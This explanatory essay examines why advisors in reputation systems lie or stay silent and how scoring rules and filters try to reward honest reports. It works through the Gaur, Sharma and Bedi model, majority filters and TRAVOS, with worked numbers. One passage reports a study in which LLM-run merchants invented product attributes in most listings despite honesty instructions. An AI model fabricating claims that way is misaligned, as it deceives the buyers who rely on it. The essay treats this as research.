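# Incentives for Honest Advice in Reputation Systems

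## Advisors, ratings and the reasons to lie

A reputation system collects reports about how people, firms or programs have behaved, combines them, and shows the result to anyone thinking of dealing with them. eBay uses one, and so do review sites for hotels, books and restaurants. For example, a buyer, b2, is considering a purchase from a seller it does not know, s4, and asks five other buyers, b1, b3, b4, b5 and b7, what they think of s4. *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2012) is the source of these buyers and this seller, and simulated a market of eight buyers and five sellers. In that simulation b2 has already bought from s4 and has its own view, but this example assumes for now that b2 has only the five answers to go on.

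b2 needs to ask about s4 because they are strangers. Two parties who trade every week have a shared history, and each knows that cheating today will lose them business later. Strangers have neither. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains how a reputation system provides a substitute. b2 may never buy from s4 again, but s4 knows that later buyers will look back on this sale. Without that prospect, buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad ones refuse to pay full price, the good sellers leave, and the worst remain. The substitute works only if the parties stay long enough to have a future, someone records the feedback and passes it on, and buyers act on it. The first condition fails when a seller can drop a damaged name and return under a new one (re-entry, or whitewashing).

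The five buyers whom b2 consults are advisors. An advisor is an agent, human or software, that reports its opinion of a third party to someone deciding whether to deal with that party. A good advisor need not be a good seller. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, used the example of Alice, who asks Bob to recommend a car mechanic and hears about Eric. Alice needs Bob to know something about mechanics and to give his honest opinion, but only Eric needs to be able to fix a car. So a system that relies on advice has reason to keep an advisor reputation, which scores how trustworthy an agent has been as an advisor, separate from the agent's score as a buyer or seller.

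A single reputation score can hide how a seller earned it. In eBay's early years, three men tried to sell a fake painting there for $135,805, and the sale fell through only because the buyer grew suspicious just before paying. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) recounts that two of the three had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other.

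Advice is honest if it matches what the advisor believes, whether or not it is accurate. If s4 sends good items nine times out of ten and b3 gets a bad one, b3's complaint is honest but gives b2 the wrong idea. If b5 has never bought from s4 and invents a complaint, b5 is lying, even if s4 later turns out to be a cheat and the complaint was right. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives a numerical example in which good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad plumbers 15% of the time. A client who starts out 80% sure that her plumber is good, and then sees poor work, should lower that figure to 32%. If she then tells her neighbours that he is a bad plumber, she is being honest but has about a one in three chance of being wrong.

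Two honest buyers can disagree about a film because their tastes differ. Jøsang warned that a reputation system will normally treat such a disagreement as evidence about the provider's reliability. A filter for unfair ratings can also mistake it for evidence against the advisor and produce a false flag, an honest report that the system classifies as dishonest.

### Why advisors lie, and why they keep quiet

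An advisor has a reason to lie when it has a stake in what b2 does next. It may want to help an ally. If b1 is a friend of s4, or is s4 under another name, praising s4 brings in a sale. It may also want to harm a rival, for instance when b5 sells the same goods. Jurca and Faltings cited press reports of both. Some authors had written fake Amazon reviews to promote their own books and disparage competing titles, and hotel reviews on TripAdvisor had similar problems. A third motive is to keep a good seller to oneself. If s4 has little stock, or a restaurant has few tables, a happy customer loses something by recommending it. This lie is hard to catch because a lukewarm report from a regular customer looks ordinary.

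Other motives have less to do with profit. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) pointed out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that raters may want to be nice, may shade a report to look better to others, or may fear retaliation. On a site where buyer and seller rate each other, a buyer who complains can expect a bad rating in return. Resnick and colleagues also noted that one party could blackmail another by threatening bad feedback unrelated to performance.

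Advisors may stay silent because forming an opinion and writing it down takes effort, and the benefit goes to somebody else. These incentives alone would lead almost nobody to leave feedback, but Miller and colleagues cited a large sample from 1999 in which eBay users left feedback on more than half of transactions. Resnick and colleagues attributed this to community spirit, gratitude, or a desire for revenge.

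A score can mislead even when every report behind it is honest, because the people who stay silent are not a random sample. On Amazon, ratings of books and CDs tended to fall at the two ends of the scale. When researchers ran controlled experiments on the same items, opinions clustered in the middle, and the researchers concluded that people with moderate views rarely post. eBay users commonly negotiated before leaving a bad rating, so only really bad performance got reported.

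A flat fee per report would get advisors to report but give them no reason to be honest, since b7 would earn as much for an invented answer as for a careful one. The payment has to depend on what the advisor reports.

Lies do more damage when advisors coordinate them. Gaur and colleagues distinguished ballot stuffing, in which a group gives a seller false praise to raise its reputation, from bad-mouthing, in which a group gives false criticism to lower it. They set aside unfair ratings by lone individuals, arguing that these are few and that high and low ones tend to cancel out. That is reasonable for a seller with hundreds of ratings, but much less so for b2, which has five.

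### The Beta reputation score

To see how much damage a few lies can do, one needs a rule for turning reports into a score. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a simple one that still serves as a reference point:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports. The rule assumes that s4 has some fixed but unknown chance of satisfying its next buyer, and that before any reports arrive every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the reports come in, the likely values follow a Beta distribution, and the score is its average. This is the same as starting every seller with one good report and one bad one, so a seller with no reports scores 0.5. A seller with seven good reports and one bad scores 8/10, or 0.8, a little below its raw success rate of 0.875, because eight reports are not much evidence.

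The table shows what two false reports do to sellers with records of different lengths.

| Honest record | Score | After two false bad reports | After two false good reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 good, 7 bad | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 70 good, 10 bad | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A long record protects a seller's score well against lies. When the record is short, lies move the score most if they contradict the evidence. Bad-mouthing lowers the score of the seller with seven good reports by 0.13, while ballot stuffing raises it by only 0.03. For the poor seller, ballot stuffing has the larger effect. Unfortunately, these are also the lies people have most reason to tell, because rivals want to attack good sellers and accomplices want to praise bad ones.

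If all five of b2's advisors honestly report that s4 is good, the score is 6/7, or 0.86. If b4 and b5 lie and call it bad, the score is 4/7, or 0.57, which is not much higher than the score of a seller with no reports. The formula counts every report equally and assumes that the reports are independent, which they are not when advisors collude. Jøsang and Ismail added an optional rule that discounts reports from advisors with poor reputations, but somebody must first establish those reputations.

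Thin records are common in newer markets. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents leave feedback on one another, and its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements of these registries on three blockchains, where more than 98% of feedback records contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. For rating-style feedback with a trust threshold of 90, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent over the threshold on all three. Under the Beta formula, one good report would raise an unrated agent's score from 0.50 to only 0.67. A more cautious formula slows manipulation but doesn't distinguish real praise from fake.

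### Making honesty the best choice

The simplest remedy is to ask people, or programs, to be honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on merchants run by large language models. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product attributes in 63 to 80% of listings, depending on the model, even when explicitly told to be honest. These merchants were selling their own goods, not advising buyers, but an advisor with a stake in the sale faces much the same temptation. The alternative is to change the incentives, and economists have a few standard terms for this.

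A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in a country where everyone else drives on the right. A rule is incentive compatible if each agent does best under it by reporting honestly. Jurca and Faltings used the term more specifically to mean that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by lying when the others report honestly. If b1, b3 and b4 are lying, such a rule doesn't guarantee that b5 does best by telling the truth. A stronger rule would make honesty the best choice whatever the others do, but such rules are harder to find.

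Miller and colleagues also noted that if advisors gain nothing from any report, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of answering, including at random. A useful reward rule has to make the honest report strictly better for the advisor than the alternatives.

Proper scoring rules are designed to encourage honest forecasts. Suppose that b3, instead of reporting "good" or "bad", states a probability that s4 will deliver as promised, and that everyone later finds out whether it did. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into points. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives them a lower expected score.

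The obvious rule, which gives an advisor points equal to the probability it assigned to whatever happened, encourages exaggeration. Suppose advisor b3 believes an event has probability 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.

The quadratic scoring rule removes the temptation. It awards twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For a forecast q that s4 will deliver, that is 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if it does and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it doesn't. With a belief of 0.7, the scores are:

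| Forecast | Score if s4 delivers | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The expected score is 0.58 − 2(q − 0.7)², which is highest when q is 0.7. Bolder forecasts still score higher when they come true, but on average the loss when they fail outweighs the gain.

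The formula also has a weakness, which is that the average penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, so small lies go nearly unpunished. Saying 0.75 instead of 0.70 lowers b3's score by only 0.005 points on average. If an ally pays b3 the equivalent of 0.4 points for each unit of probability it reports, b3's best forecast moves from 0.70 to 0.80. Multiplying all the scores by ten brings it back to 0.71. Miller and colleagues noted that such rescaling leaves a rule proper, so an operator that can afford it can increase the rewards until they cover the effort of reporting and outweigh most bribes.

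All of this assumes that somebody eventually observes the outcome. Often nobody does, or only the buyer does, and then the system needs another way to decide whether advice was honest. Every mechanism that rewards or punishes advisors depends on that decision. Gaur and colleagues' model uses three. The first is a gain in advisor reputation for reports judged honest, which makes buyers more likely to consult the advisor again. The second is opinion weight, the share an advisor's report has in the combined opinion, which grows as the advisor's record of honest reports gets longer. The third is a reciprocal penalty, a loss of standing for advice judged dishonest, which Gaur and colleagues justified on the principle that "wrong advice is worse than no advice".

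## A marketplace model that combines reputation, weight and penalty

Gaur and colleagues designed their model for a market without a central record-keeper. Each buyer keeps its own scores, from 0 to 1, for the sellers it has dealt with, and a separate set for the buyers who advise it. An advisor can therefore have a high reputation with one buyer and a low one with another.

A round of the model starts after a purchase. In Gaur and colleagues' example, buyer b2 buys from seller s4 for 1,800, compares what arrived with what it expected, and raises or lowers its own score for s4, which comes to 0.389. b2 then asks other buyers for their scores of s4, discards those it considers dishonest, averages the rest, and raises or lowers the reputation of each advisor it has judged. It uses the advice to correct its view of s4 before the next purchase.

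### Whom the buyer asks

b2 sorts its advisors by two thresholds, which are 0.38 and 0.15 in the case. It first asks its reputed advisors, those at 0.38 or above. If fewer than two of them answer, it turns to advisors between the thresholds. It never asks anyone who has sunk to 0.15 or below. A buyer whom b2 has never consulted starts at 0, and b2 tries such strangers with a probability that begins at 1 and falls over time to some small value.

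Under these rules, b2 will never again contact an advisor that has fallen to 0.10, but it will occasionally contact a newcomer at 0. The first advisor therefore does better to return under a new name.

Five advisors answer b2's request about s4. b2 ignores b4, whose advisor reputation is 0.31, and keeps the reports of b1, b3, b5 and b7.

### The honesty test

b2 takes its own experience of s4 as the best available measure of the truth. For each of the four reports it finds the difference from its own score of 0.389, squares it, and then averages the four squares. The result, 0.0092, works like a variance measured from b2's score instead of from the average report. b2 classifies a report as honest if it differs from 0.389 by no more than 0.0092. b1, b3 and b7 pass and b5 fails. For the average square to reach 0.0092 when the other three were so close, b5's report must have been about 0.19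 away from b2's score.

Many earlier filters compared each report with the average of all the reports. Gaur and colleagues objected that when there are only a few reports, the true value may lie near one end of the range. Comparing reports with the buyer's own experience instead also protects the buyer against a lying majority. Sharma, Gaur and Bedi (2016), in *Safeguarding Buyers with Attack-Resilient Reputation Parameters*, tested this in a later version of the model, using a simulated market of 30 buyers and 10 sellers. One buyer consulted nine advisors: two were always fair, two alternated, and five always lied. Under a majority rule, the two fair advisors lost the most reputation and the liars gained. When the buyer compared reports with its own experience, the fair advisors gained reputation after the first few transactions and the liars eventually fell below the threshold.

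Buyers who are new to the seller need advice most, but they can't use this protection. Sharma and colleagues have them measure deviation from the advisors' average, so a lying majority can mislead them as before.

The 2012 test also contains a mistake. It compares a difference with an average of squared differences, and numbers below 1 shrink when squared. If all four advisors give s4 a score 0.1 higher than b2's, the threshold is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and b2 classifies all four as dishonest. Taking the square root of the average would fix this. The threshold in this example would be 0.1, and all four would pass. In the published case it would be 0.096, and b5 would still fail.

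Because of the mistake, the verdicts depend on the scale. If b2 kept its scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, b5's difference would be 19 and the threshold would be 92, so b5 would pass.

Whether an advisor passes also depends on how badly the other advisors lie. Suppose b1, b3 and b7 each report 0.394, which is 0.005 above b2's score. If b5's report is 0.19 off, the threshold rises to about 0.009 and all three pass. If b5 also reports 0.394, the threshold drops to 0.000025 and all four fail.

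The test as printed has another gap, because it does not take the absolute value of the difference. A report below b2's score gives a negative difference, which is always under the threshold. An advisor who bad-mouths s4 with a score of 0 would therefore pass and gain reputation. That score would also raise the threshold to at least 0.038, which would make ballot stuffing by others easier. Gaur and colleagues describe the test in terms of distance, so they may have meant the absolute value, but the formula as written stops only excessive praise.

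Even a corrected test would rely heavily on b2's experience, which may be thin. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, set out how the buyer blends its own score with the advice:

overall score = α × own score + (1 − α) × combined advice

α is 0 before the first purchase from a seller and rises by about 0.01 with each one, so after roughly 100 purchases the buyer stops using advice about that seller. A buyer with one or two purchases therefore gives its own experience almost no weight in the score, yet uses that same experience alone to decide who is lying. If its one purchase was unlucky, it will punish the advisors who had ordinary luck.

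Advisors can also be judged by how the purchase turns out. *Sharing Models of Sellers amongst Buying Agents in Electronic Marketplaces*, by Regan, Tran and Cohen, describes an earlier model in which the buyer asks for advice before it buys. An advisor gains if it predicted a good seller and the buyer was satisfied, or a bad seller and the buyer was not. A single purchase is a noisy test, but it means the buyer doesn't judge the advice by its old opinion of the seller.

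Regan and colleagues also correct for advisors who are honest but strict. In their worked example, reputations run from −1 to 1, and two advisors consistently rate sellers about 1 point lower than the buyer does. The buyer adds 1 to those advisors' reports, ignores an advisor it doesn't yet trust, and drops an outlying report. These steps raise the honest seller's average from −0.34 to 0.30 and lower the cheat's from 0.13 to −0.25. Gaur and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring all buyers to compute reputations in the same way, which copies of one program could do but people with different tastes could not.

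### How much each opinion counts

b2 now has three reports left and must decide how much each one counts. The weight formula is

w = 1 − e^(−κζ)

where ζ (zeta) summarises the advisor's record:

ζ = 0.6 × (percentage of past reports judged honest) + 0.3 × (number judged honest) × J

The values 0.6, 0.3 and κ = 0.95 were chosen for the case. J is a bonus for persistence that starts at 1 and grows by 0.01 with each honest report, so it is 1.2 for b1, who has 20 honest reports. For b1, ζ = 0.6 × 76.92 + 0.3 × 20 × 1.2 ≈ 53.4. The exponential then turns ζ, which can grow without limit, into a weight between 0 and 1.

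| Advisor | Reports judged honest | Percentage honest | ζ | w | Share of combined opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 20 | 76.92 | 53.4 | 0.396 | 32.7% |
| b3 | 14 | 82.3 | 54.2 | 0.401 | 33.0% |
| b7 | 9 | 90 | 56.9 | 0.416 | 34.3% |

The combined opinion is the average of the reports weighted by w, which comes to 0.3875, while b2's own opinion is 0.389. The two are close because b2 has already discarded the reports that disagreed with its own opinion. The advice can therefore move b2's score for s4 by at most 0.0015, whatever the value of α.

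b1 has given more than twice as many honest reports as b7 and has the lowest weight. This is because the percentage dominates the formula. The ordering is defensible, since b2 has judged about six of b1's reports dishonest and only one of b7's. The Beta formula, applied to the advisors' own records, would rank them the same way, with 0.75 for b1 and 0.83 for b7.

The formula does worse with beginners. An advisor with a single report, judged honest, has a perfect percentage and a weight of 0.43, which is higher than any of the three. The Beta formula would give it 0.67 and rank it last. An advisor with 100 honest reports out of 100 would get a weight of only 0.68. If the weight is meant to reward a long honest record, the reward is small and starts too early.

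The weights in the table also depend on Gaur and colleagues setting e to 1.01 instead of its usual mathematical value of about 2.718. This was deliberate, as Gaur and Sharma had already defined e as a constant with that value. It shrinks every exponent about a hundredfold. With the usual e, the three weights would differ from 1 only after more than twenty decimal places, and b2 would be taking a plain average. A programmer who used a standard exponential function would therefore effectively remove the weighting without noticing.

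Regan and colleagues had argued against such weights. They thought a buyer should count an advisor's predictions in full while the advisor is reputable and ignore them afterward. In the published case, the two approaches give almost the same answer.

### Gains and losses of reputation

An advisor judged honest moves part of the way from its present reputation, r, towards 1:

new r = r + Ω(1 − r), where Ω = 1 − e^(−Λx)

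Here x is the value of the sale and Λ is a constant, 0.001 in the case. With e at 1.01, a sale of 1,800 gives Ω = 0.01775. An advisor judged dishonest loses reputation by a similar formula:

new r = r − φ(1 − r), where φ = p × Ω

The penalty factor p must be at least 1, so that an advisor loses at least as much for a lie as it gains for an honest report. The case uses p = 1.5 and φ = 0.02663. The table shows the results of the two formulas for advisors of different standing.

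| Reputation before | Gain if judged honest | Loss if judged dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Shrinking the gain near the top makes sense because it keeps r from passing 1. The loss shrinks there too, which is a serious flaw. An advisor at 0.9, whom b2 is sure to consult, loses about 0.003 for a lie. An advisor at 0.4, who is barely on the list, loses about 0.016 for the same lie. At the bottom of the scale the loss is too large, and a stranger at 0 whom b2 judges dishonest falls to −0.027. Gaur and colleagues had criticised another model for negative reputations, which give a low-rated agent a reason to leave and return. A loss proportional to r would avoid both problems.

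Related models also penalize participants with low reputations more than those with high ones. Gaur and Sharma do this for sellers, with a penalty factor of 2. In their table, a seller with a reputation of 0.37 that cheats on a sale of 20,000 drops to 0.14. By the same formula, a seller at 0.9 would drop only to 0.86. Regan and colleagues subtract a constant times (1 − r) from any advisor with a positive reputation r. In their example, the deceptive advisor at 0.1 loses 0.36, while one at 0.9 would lose 0.04.

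Using the true value of e would not help either. It would make Ω 0.83 and φ 1.25, so one honest report would raise an advisor from 0.4 to 0.90, and one dishonest report would lower it to −0.35.

On sales of 1,800, about one and a half honest reports cancel one lie, whatever the advisor's reputation. Each honest report multiplies the gap between the advisor's reputation and 1 by 0.98225, and each lie multiplies it by 1.02663. An advisor could therefore lie in two of every five reports and its reputation would still rise slowly. After 20 reports in this pattern, its weight would be 0.32, about three quarters of b7's.

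Gaur and colleagues justified the penalty factor with the maxim that reputation is "hard to build but easy to tear down". With their numbers, both take many reports. An advisor needs 102 honest reports on sales of 1,800 to climb from 0.38 to 0.9, and then 70 lies in a row to fall off b2's list of reputed advisors. At p = 1, the lowest value they allow, one honest report more than makes up for one lie. The value of p would have to be nearly 10 to keep the reputation of an advisor who lies one time in ten from rising.

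Sharma and colleagues addressed part of this problem for sellers. They derived a minimum penalty under which one act of cheating lowers a seller's reputation by more than the next honest sale restores, so a seller that alternates between the two loses reputation overall. But a seller that cheats every fifth time has four honest sales in which to recover, and the minimum penalty doesn't guarantee that it loses more than those four sales restore.

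### Why the value of the sale matters

If every report had the same weight, an advisor could build a good reputation on small sales and exploit it on a large one. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, simulated the same strategy for a seller. A seller with a reputation of 0.35 made five honest sales of 700 each and then cheated on a sixth, worth 2,000. In that version of the model, a sale of 2,000 changed the reputation only about a third more than a sale of 700. The 2012 formula does better because its reputation changes are almost proportional to the value of the sale, up to several thousand.

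That still doesn't close the loophole for advisors. Suppose an advisor with a reputation of 0.35 reports honestly on five sales of 700 and lies about a sale of 2,000. With p at 1.5, the lie lowers its reputation by about as much as 4.3 of the honest reports raised it, so the advisor ends at 0.354, slightly above where it started. To keep its reputation from falling, an advisor has to be honest on sales worth roughly one and a half times the total value of the sales it lies about.

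The opinion weight has no such protection. It depends on the number and percentage of honest reports, and a report about a sale of 5 counts as much as one about a sale of 5,000. An advisor can therefore build up weight through honest reports on small sales, then use it to give dishonest advice about a large one.

### The duty to answer

The model also needs advisors to reply, so Gaur and colleagues require a buyer to answer every request from anyone on its own list of reputed advisors. b2 relies on b3, so when b3 asks about a seller, b2 has to help. If b3 also counts b2 among its reputed advisors, each can rely on the other and neither has to ask strangers. Honest advice thus earns a buyer advice in return.

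Gaur and colleagues confine this argument to honest peers who don't compete with one another, so it doesn't cover a rival seller or a customer who wants to keep a seller's small stock for themselves. The model also can't enforce the duty. Reputations change only for advisors whose reports the buyer has judged, so an advisor who stays silent isn't penalized.

An advisor that is unsure of passing the test may do better to stay silent. Let q be the chance that b2 will judge its report honest. Answering raises its reputation on average only if q × Ω is greater than (1 − q) × φ, so q must exceed p / (1 + p). With p at 1.5, the advisor should answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of passing. With p at 4, it needs more than an 80% chance. A heavier penalty therefore discourages doubtful advice as well as lies, while the duty to answer encourages advisors to respond.

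Whether that is good depends on the principle behind the penalty, that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Gaur and colleagues defend it by describing wrong advice as an attempt to mislead the buyer through collusion. This is reasonable for deliberate lies, since b2 would be better off with its own score than with a false one. But the test doesn't measure intent, so honest advisors whose experience of s4 differs from b2's also fail it, and their reports are the ones that could give b2 new information. The 2016 version, "fake advice is worse than no advice", is easier to defend, but the buyer still decides whether a report is fake by how far it differs from the buyer's own score.

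### Does honesty pay?

The 2012 case simulates a single request for advice in a small market. It shows that a buyer can carry out the steps in order and that doing so rejects one outlying report. It doesn't compare the result with any other method or follow the advisors over repeated rounds. Its advisors don't consider what they would gain by lying, so the simulation can't show that honesty is any advisor's best choice. The 2016 test with nine advisors ran for several rounds, but its advisors also followed fixed patterns and never adjusted their lies to the rule.

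Gaur and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason for optimism, the folk theorem of game theory. Sufficiently patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation, because each can punish the others later for cheating now. Gaur and colleagues restrict advice to a small group of reputed advisors partly to create these conditions. But the theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the punishments are strong enough, not that a loss of 0.003 is enough to deter an advisor at 0.9 who wants to help an ally.

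The model can penalize honesty even in an advisor with no ally or rival. Suppose b7 has had good experiences with s4 and believes s4's score should be 0.6, but has reason to think that b2 would score s4 near 0.39. If b7 reports 0.6, it will probably fail the test and lose reputation, whereas it will pass and gain reputation if it reports 0.39. An advisor who cares only about its reputation should therefore report what it expects b2 to think, so the rule is not incentive compatible, even if everyone else is honest. Zhang, Cohen and Larson proved that buyers are better off reporting honestly under a different mechanism, in which sellers reward the buyers who are most respected in their social networks.

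## Telling honest advice from dishonest advice

Nobody can observe what an advisor believes, so a reputation system has to test the advisor's report against something it can observe. Two numbers describe how accurate the test is. The catch rate, p, is the chance that the system classifies a dishonest report as dishonest. The false-flag rate, q, is the chance that it classifies an honest report as dishonest. (This p is not the one in Gaur and colleagues' penalty formula.) A perfect test has p = 1 and q = 0. If a test flags reports at random, p equals q and its verdicts give no information about honesty, even when p is high.

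The system can compare an advisor's report with the buyer's own experience of the seller, as Gaur and colleagues do with a test of squared distances. It can also compare the report with what most other advisors say, or with how later purchases turn out. Each method can fail, but in different circumstances.

### The majority as judge

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska built a majority filter on the Beta formula. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, describe and test it. It has four steps:

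1. Add up every advisor's good and bad reports about the seller and calculate the combined score.
2. For each advisor, use its own reports alone to work out a range of plausible scores, from the 1% point to the 99% point of its Beta distribution.
3. Reject each advisor whose range doesn't contain the combined score.
4. Recalculate the combined score from the advisors who remain, and repeat until nobody else drops out.

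Suppose a buyer asks ten advisors about a seller that delivers nine times out of ten. Each advisor has bought from the seller ten times. The honest advisors report nine good purchases and one bad, which gives a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.99 for the seller's delivery rate. The liars report one good purchase and nine bad, which gives a range of 0.01 to 0.47.

| Liars among ten | Score from all reports | Advisors rejected | Score after filtering | p | q |
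|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | The 3 liars | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.58 | The 4 liars | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | All ten | None | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.42 | The 4 honest advisors | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |

The filter works perfectly with three liars, but with six it throws out every honest advisor and makes the score much worse than if b2 had averaged all the reports.

The filter is also sensitive to its bounds. Zhang and colleagues give the lower bound as 0.1 in their text but 0.01 in their diagram of the test. With 0.1, the honest range would start at 0.69, and the filter would reject all ten advisors even if only three were liars.

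Dishonest advisors can form a majority without a large conspiracy. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *TRAVOS* that when nobody has yet dealt with a seller, only advisors with a reason to lie offer an opinion.

Giving credible advisors more say doesn't solve this if advisors gain credibility by agreeing with the group. *A two-level solution to fight against dishonest opinions in recommendation-based trust systems* (Abdel Wahab, Bentahar and colleagues, 2020) weights each recommendation by its advisor's credibility and pools them by Dempster's rule, a way of combining evidence that leaves room for uncertainty. Advisors who agree with the pooled verdict gain credibility, and the others lose it. The method is meant to withstand a dishonest majority, and it can if the honest advisors already have much higher credibility. But if the ten advisors in the example all start at 0.5 and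 six of them lie, the pooled belief is 0.80 that the seller is untrustworthy and 0.19 that it is trustworthy. The liars rise to the maximum credibility of 1 and the honest advisors fall to 0.31, so the next verdict will be even more lopsided. The paper's own tests used 30% attackers.

### What happened afterwards

TRAVOS, the model that Teacy and colleagues proposed, ignores the majority and looks at how things went after an advisor's earlier reports:

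1. Convert the advisor's current report into a score and find which of five equal bins it falls in, such as 0.8 to 1.
2. Find the earlier occasions on which this advisor gave a report in the same bin and the buyer then dealt with the seller in question. Count the good and bad outcomes.
3. Calculate the Beta distribution for those outcomes. The part of it that lies inside the bin is the estimated probability that the current report is accurate.
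4. Shrink the report towards "no information" according to that probability.
5. Add up the shrunken reports and calculate the seller's score.

Suppose b2 has already bought ten times after similar reports from each of the ten advisors, and nine of the ten purchases went well. The honest advisors had praised those sellers and the liars had criticised them. An honest advisor's estimated accuracy is then 0.68, and its report of nine good purchases and one bad counts as 3.7 good and 0.8 bad. A liar's estimated accuracy is below one in a million, so its report has almost no effect on the seller's score. Even with six liars, that score is 0.79, compared with 0.11 under the majority filter.

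Without this history, the method can do very little. Every advisor starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.2, the width of one bin, and the score with six liars is 0.46. That is far from the true value of 0.9 but close to 0.5, which means "don't know".

TRAVOS also fails to catch false warnings that buyers believe. If b2 believes one, it doesn't buy, so it never finds out that the warning was false. A liar who bad-mouths good sellers can therefore keep its standing with the buyers who believe it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulation of a scoring system for software agents. A filter cut off the traffic that would have supplied evidence, and detection fell to an F1 score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect.

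Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, keep one weight for each advisor. It starts at 1, and the buyer updates it after forming its own rating of the seller. Leaving out the part of their method that handles uncertainty, the rule is:

new weight = old weight × (1 − |advisor's rating − buyer's rating| / 2)

If a liar reports 0.1 and the buyer finds that the seller deserves 0.9, the liar's weight drops from 1 to 0.6. An advisor who reports 0.71 instead of 0.80 loses only about 4% of its weight, so this rule also barely penalizes small lies. Weights never rise, so an honest advisor stays influential only because the liars' weights fall faster.

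The rule can also penalize honest advisors more than liars when the buyer has little experience with the seller. If b2 buys once from the good seller, is unlucky, and rates it 0, an honest advisor who said 0.9 loses 45% of its weight, while a liar who said 0.1 loses 5%.

### Mixing private and public evidence

Zhang and Cohen, in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*, judge an advisor by combining the buyer's own experience with the majority view. The buyer finds sellers that both it and the advisor have rated, and pairs up their ratings from the same short period. The advisor's private reputation is the Beta score of those pairs, with agreement counting as good and disagreement as bad. A central server computes a public reputation the same way from all the advisor's ratings, counting how often they match the majority.

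The buyer relies more on the private part as the pairs accumulate. The private part's weight is the number of pairs divided by the number needed for a reliable estimate, up to a maximum of 1. The number needed depends on how large an error the buyer will accept. At 80% confidence, the buyer needs 115 pairs for a maximum error of 0.1, 29 for 0.2 and 19 for 0.25.

In Zhang and Cohen's worked example, the buyer has 15 pairs with each advisor, and most public ratings are lies. The buyer's tolerance for error then decides whom it trusts:

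| Accepted error | Weight of private evidence | Trust in an honest advisor | Trust in a constant liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A buyer that requires more precision waits longer before trusting its own records. In the meantime it relies on advisors, which does no harm if most are honest but misleads the buyer if most are lying. The buyer can't use the formula to determine which is the case.

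### The early simulations

The tests behind these methods are old, and their liars follow fixed scripts.

| Test | Share of liars | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh | 30 of 100 agents; 10 invert their ratings and 20 exaggerate | Average gap between predicted and true rating | Fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000 |
| Teacy and colleagues | None, half or all of 20 advisors | Average error in a seller's estimated success rate | TRAVOS beat a constant guess of 0.5 with no liars or half, but not when all lied |
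| Zhang and Cohen | 30% or 60% of 80 advisors | Trust in one advisor as it lies more often | At 60%, public evidence alone eventually rewarded more lying; the mixture still penalised it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% to 80% of 90 buyers | Matthews correlation: 1 is perfect detection, 0 is chance | The majority filter was near chance at 50% and much worse beyond; TRAVOS did better and the mixture did best |

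When half the buyers lied in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the majority filter labelled nearly everyone dishonest, as in the five-liar row of the example. Its misses therefore fell towards zero, but its false positive rate rose towards 1.

The ranking isn't quite fair. Zhang and Cohen designed the mixture, and the comparison used the weight on private evidence that gave it the best performance. The mixture used private evidence alone when more than half the buyers were dishonest, but a real buyer couldn't know when that was the case. The number of bins in TRAVOS was also tuned, while the majority filter kept its recommended bounds.

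The ranking also depended on how much experience the buyers had. With 30% liars, the majority filter and the mixture did much better than TRAVOS in the first ten days, because buyers had little history of their own. Teacy and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own model. When half the advisors lied and the buyer had ten past dealings with each, adding their advice temporarily made the buyer's estimates worse than using its own experience alone. With 20 past dealings, this no longer happened.

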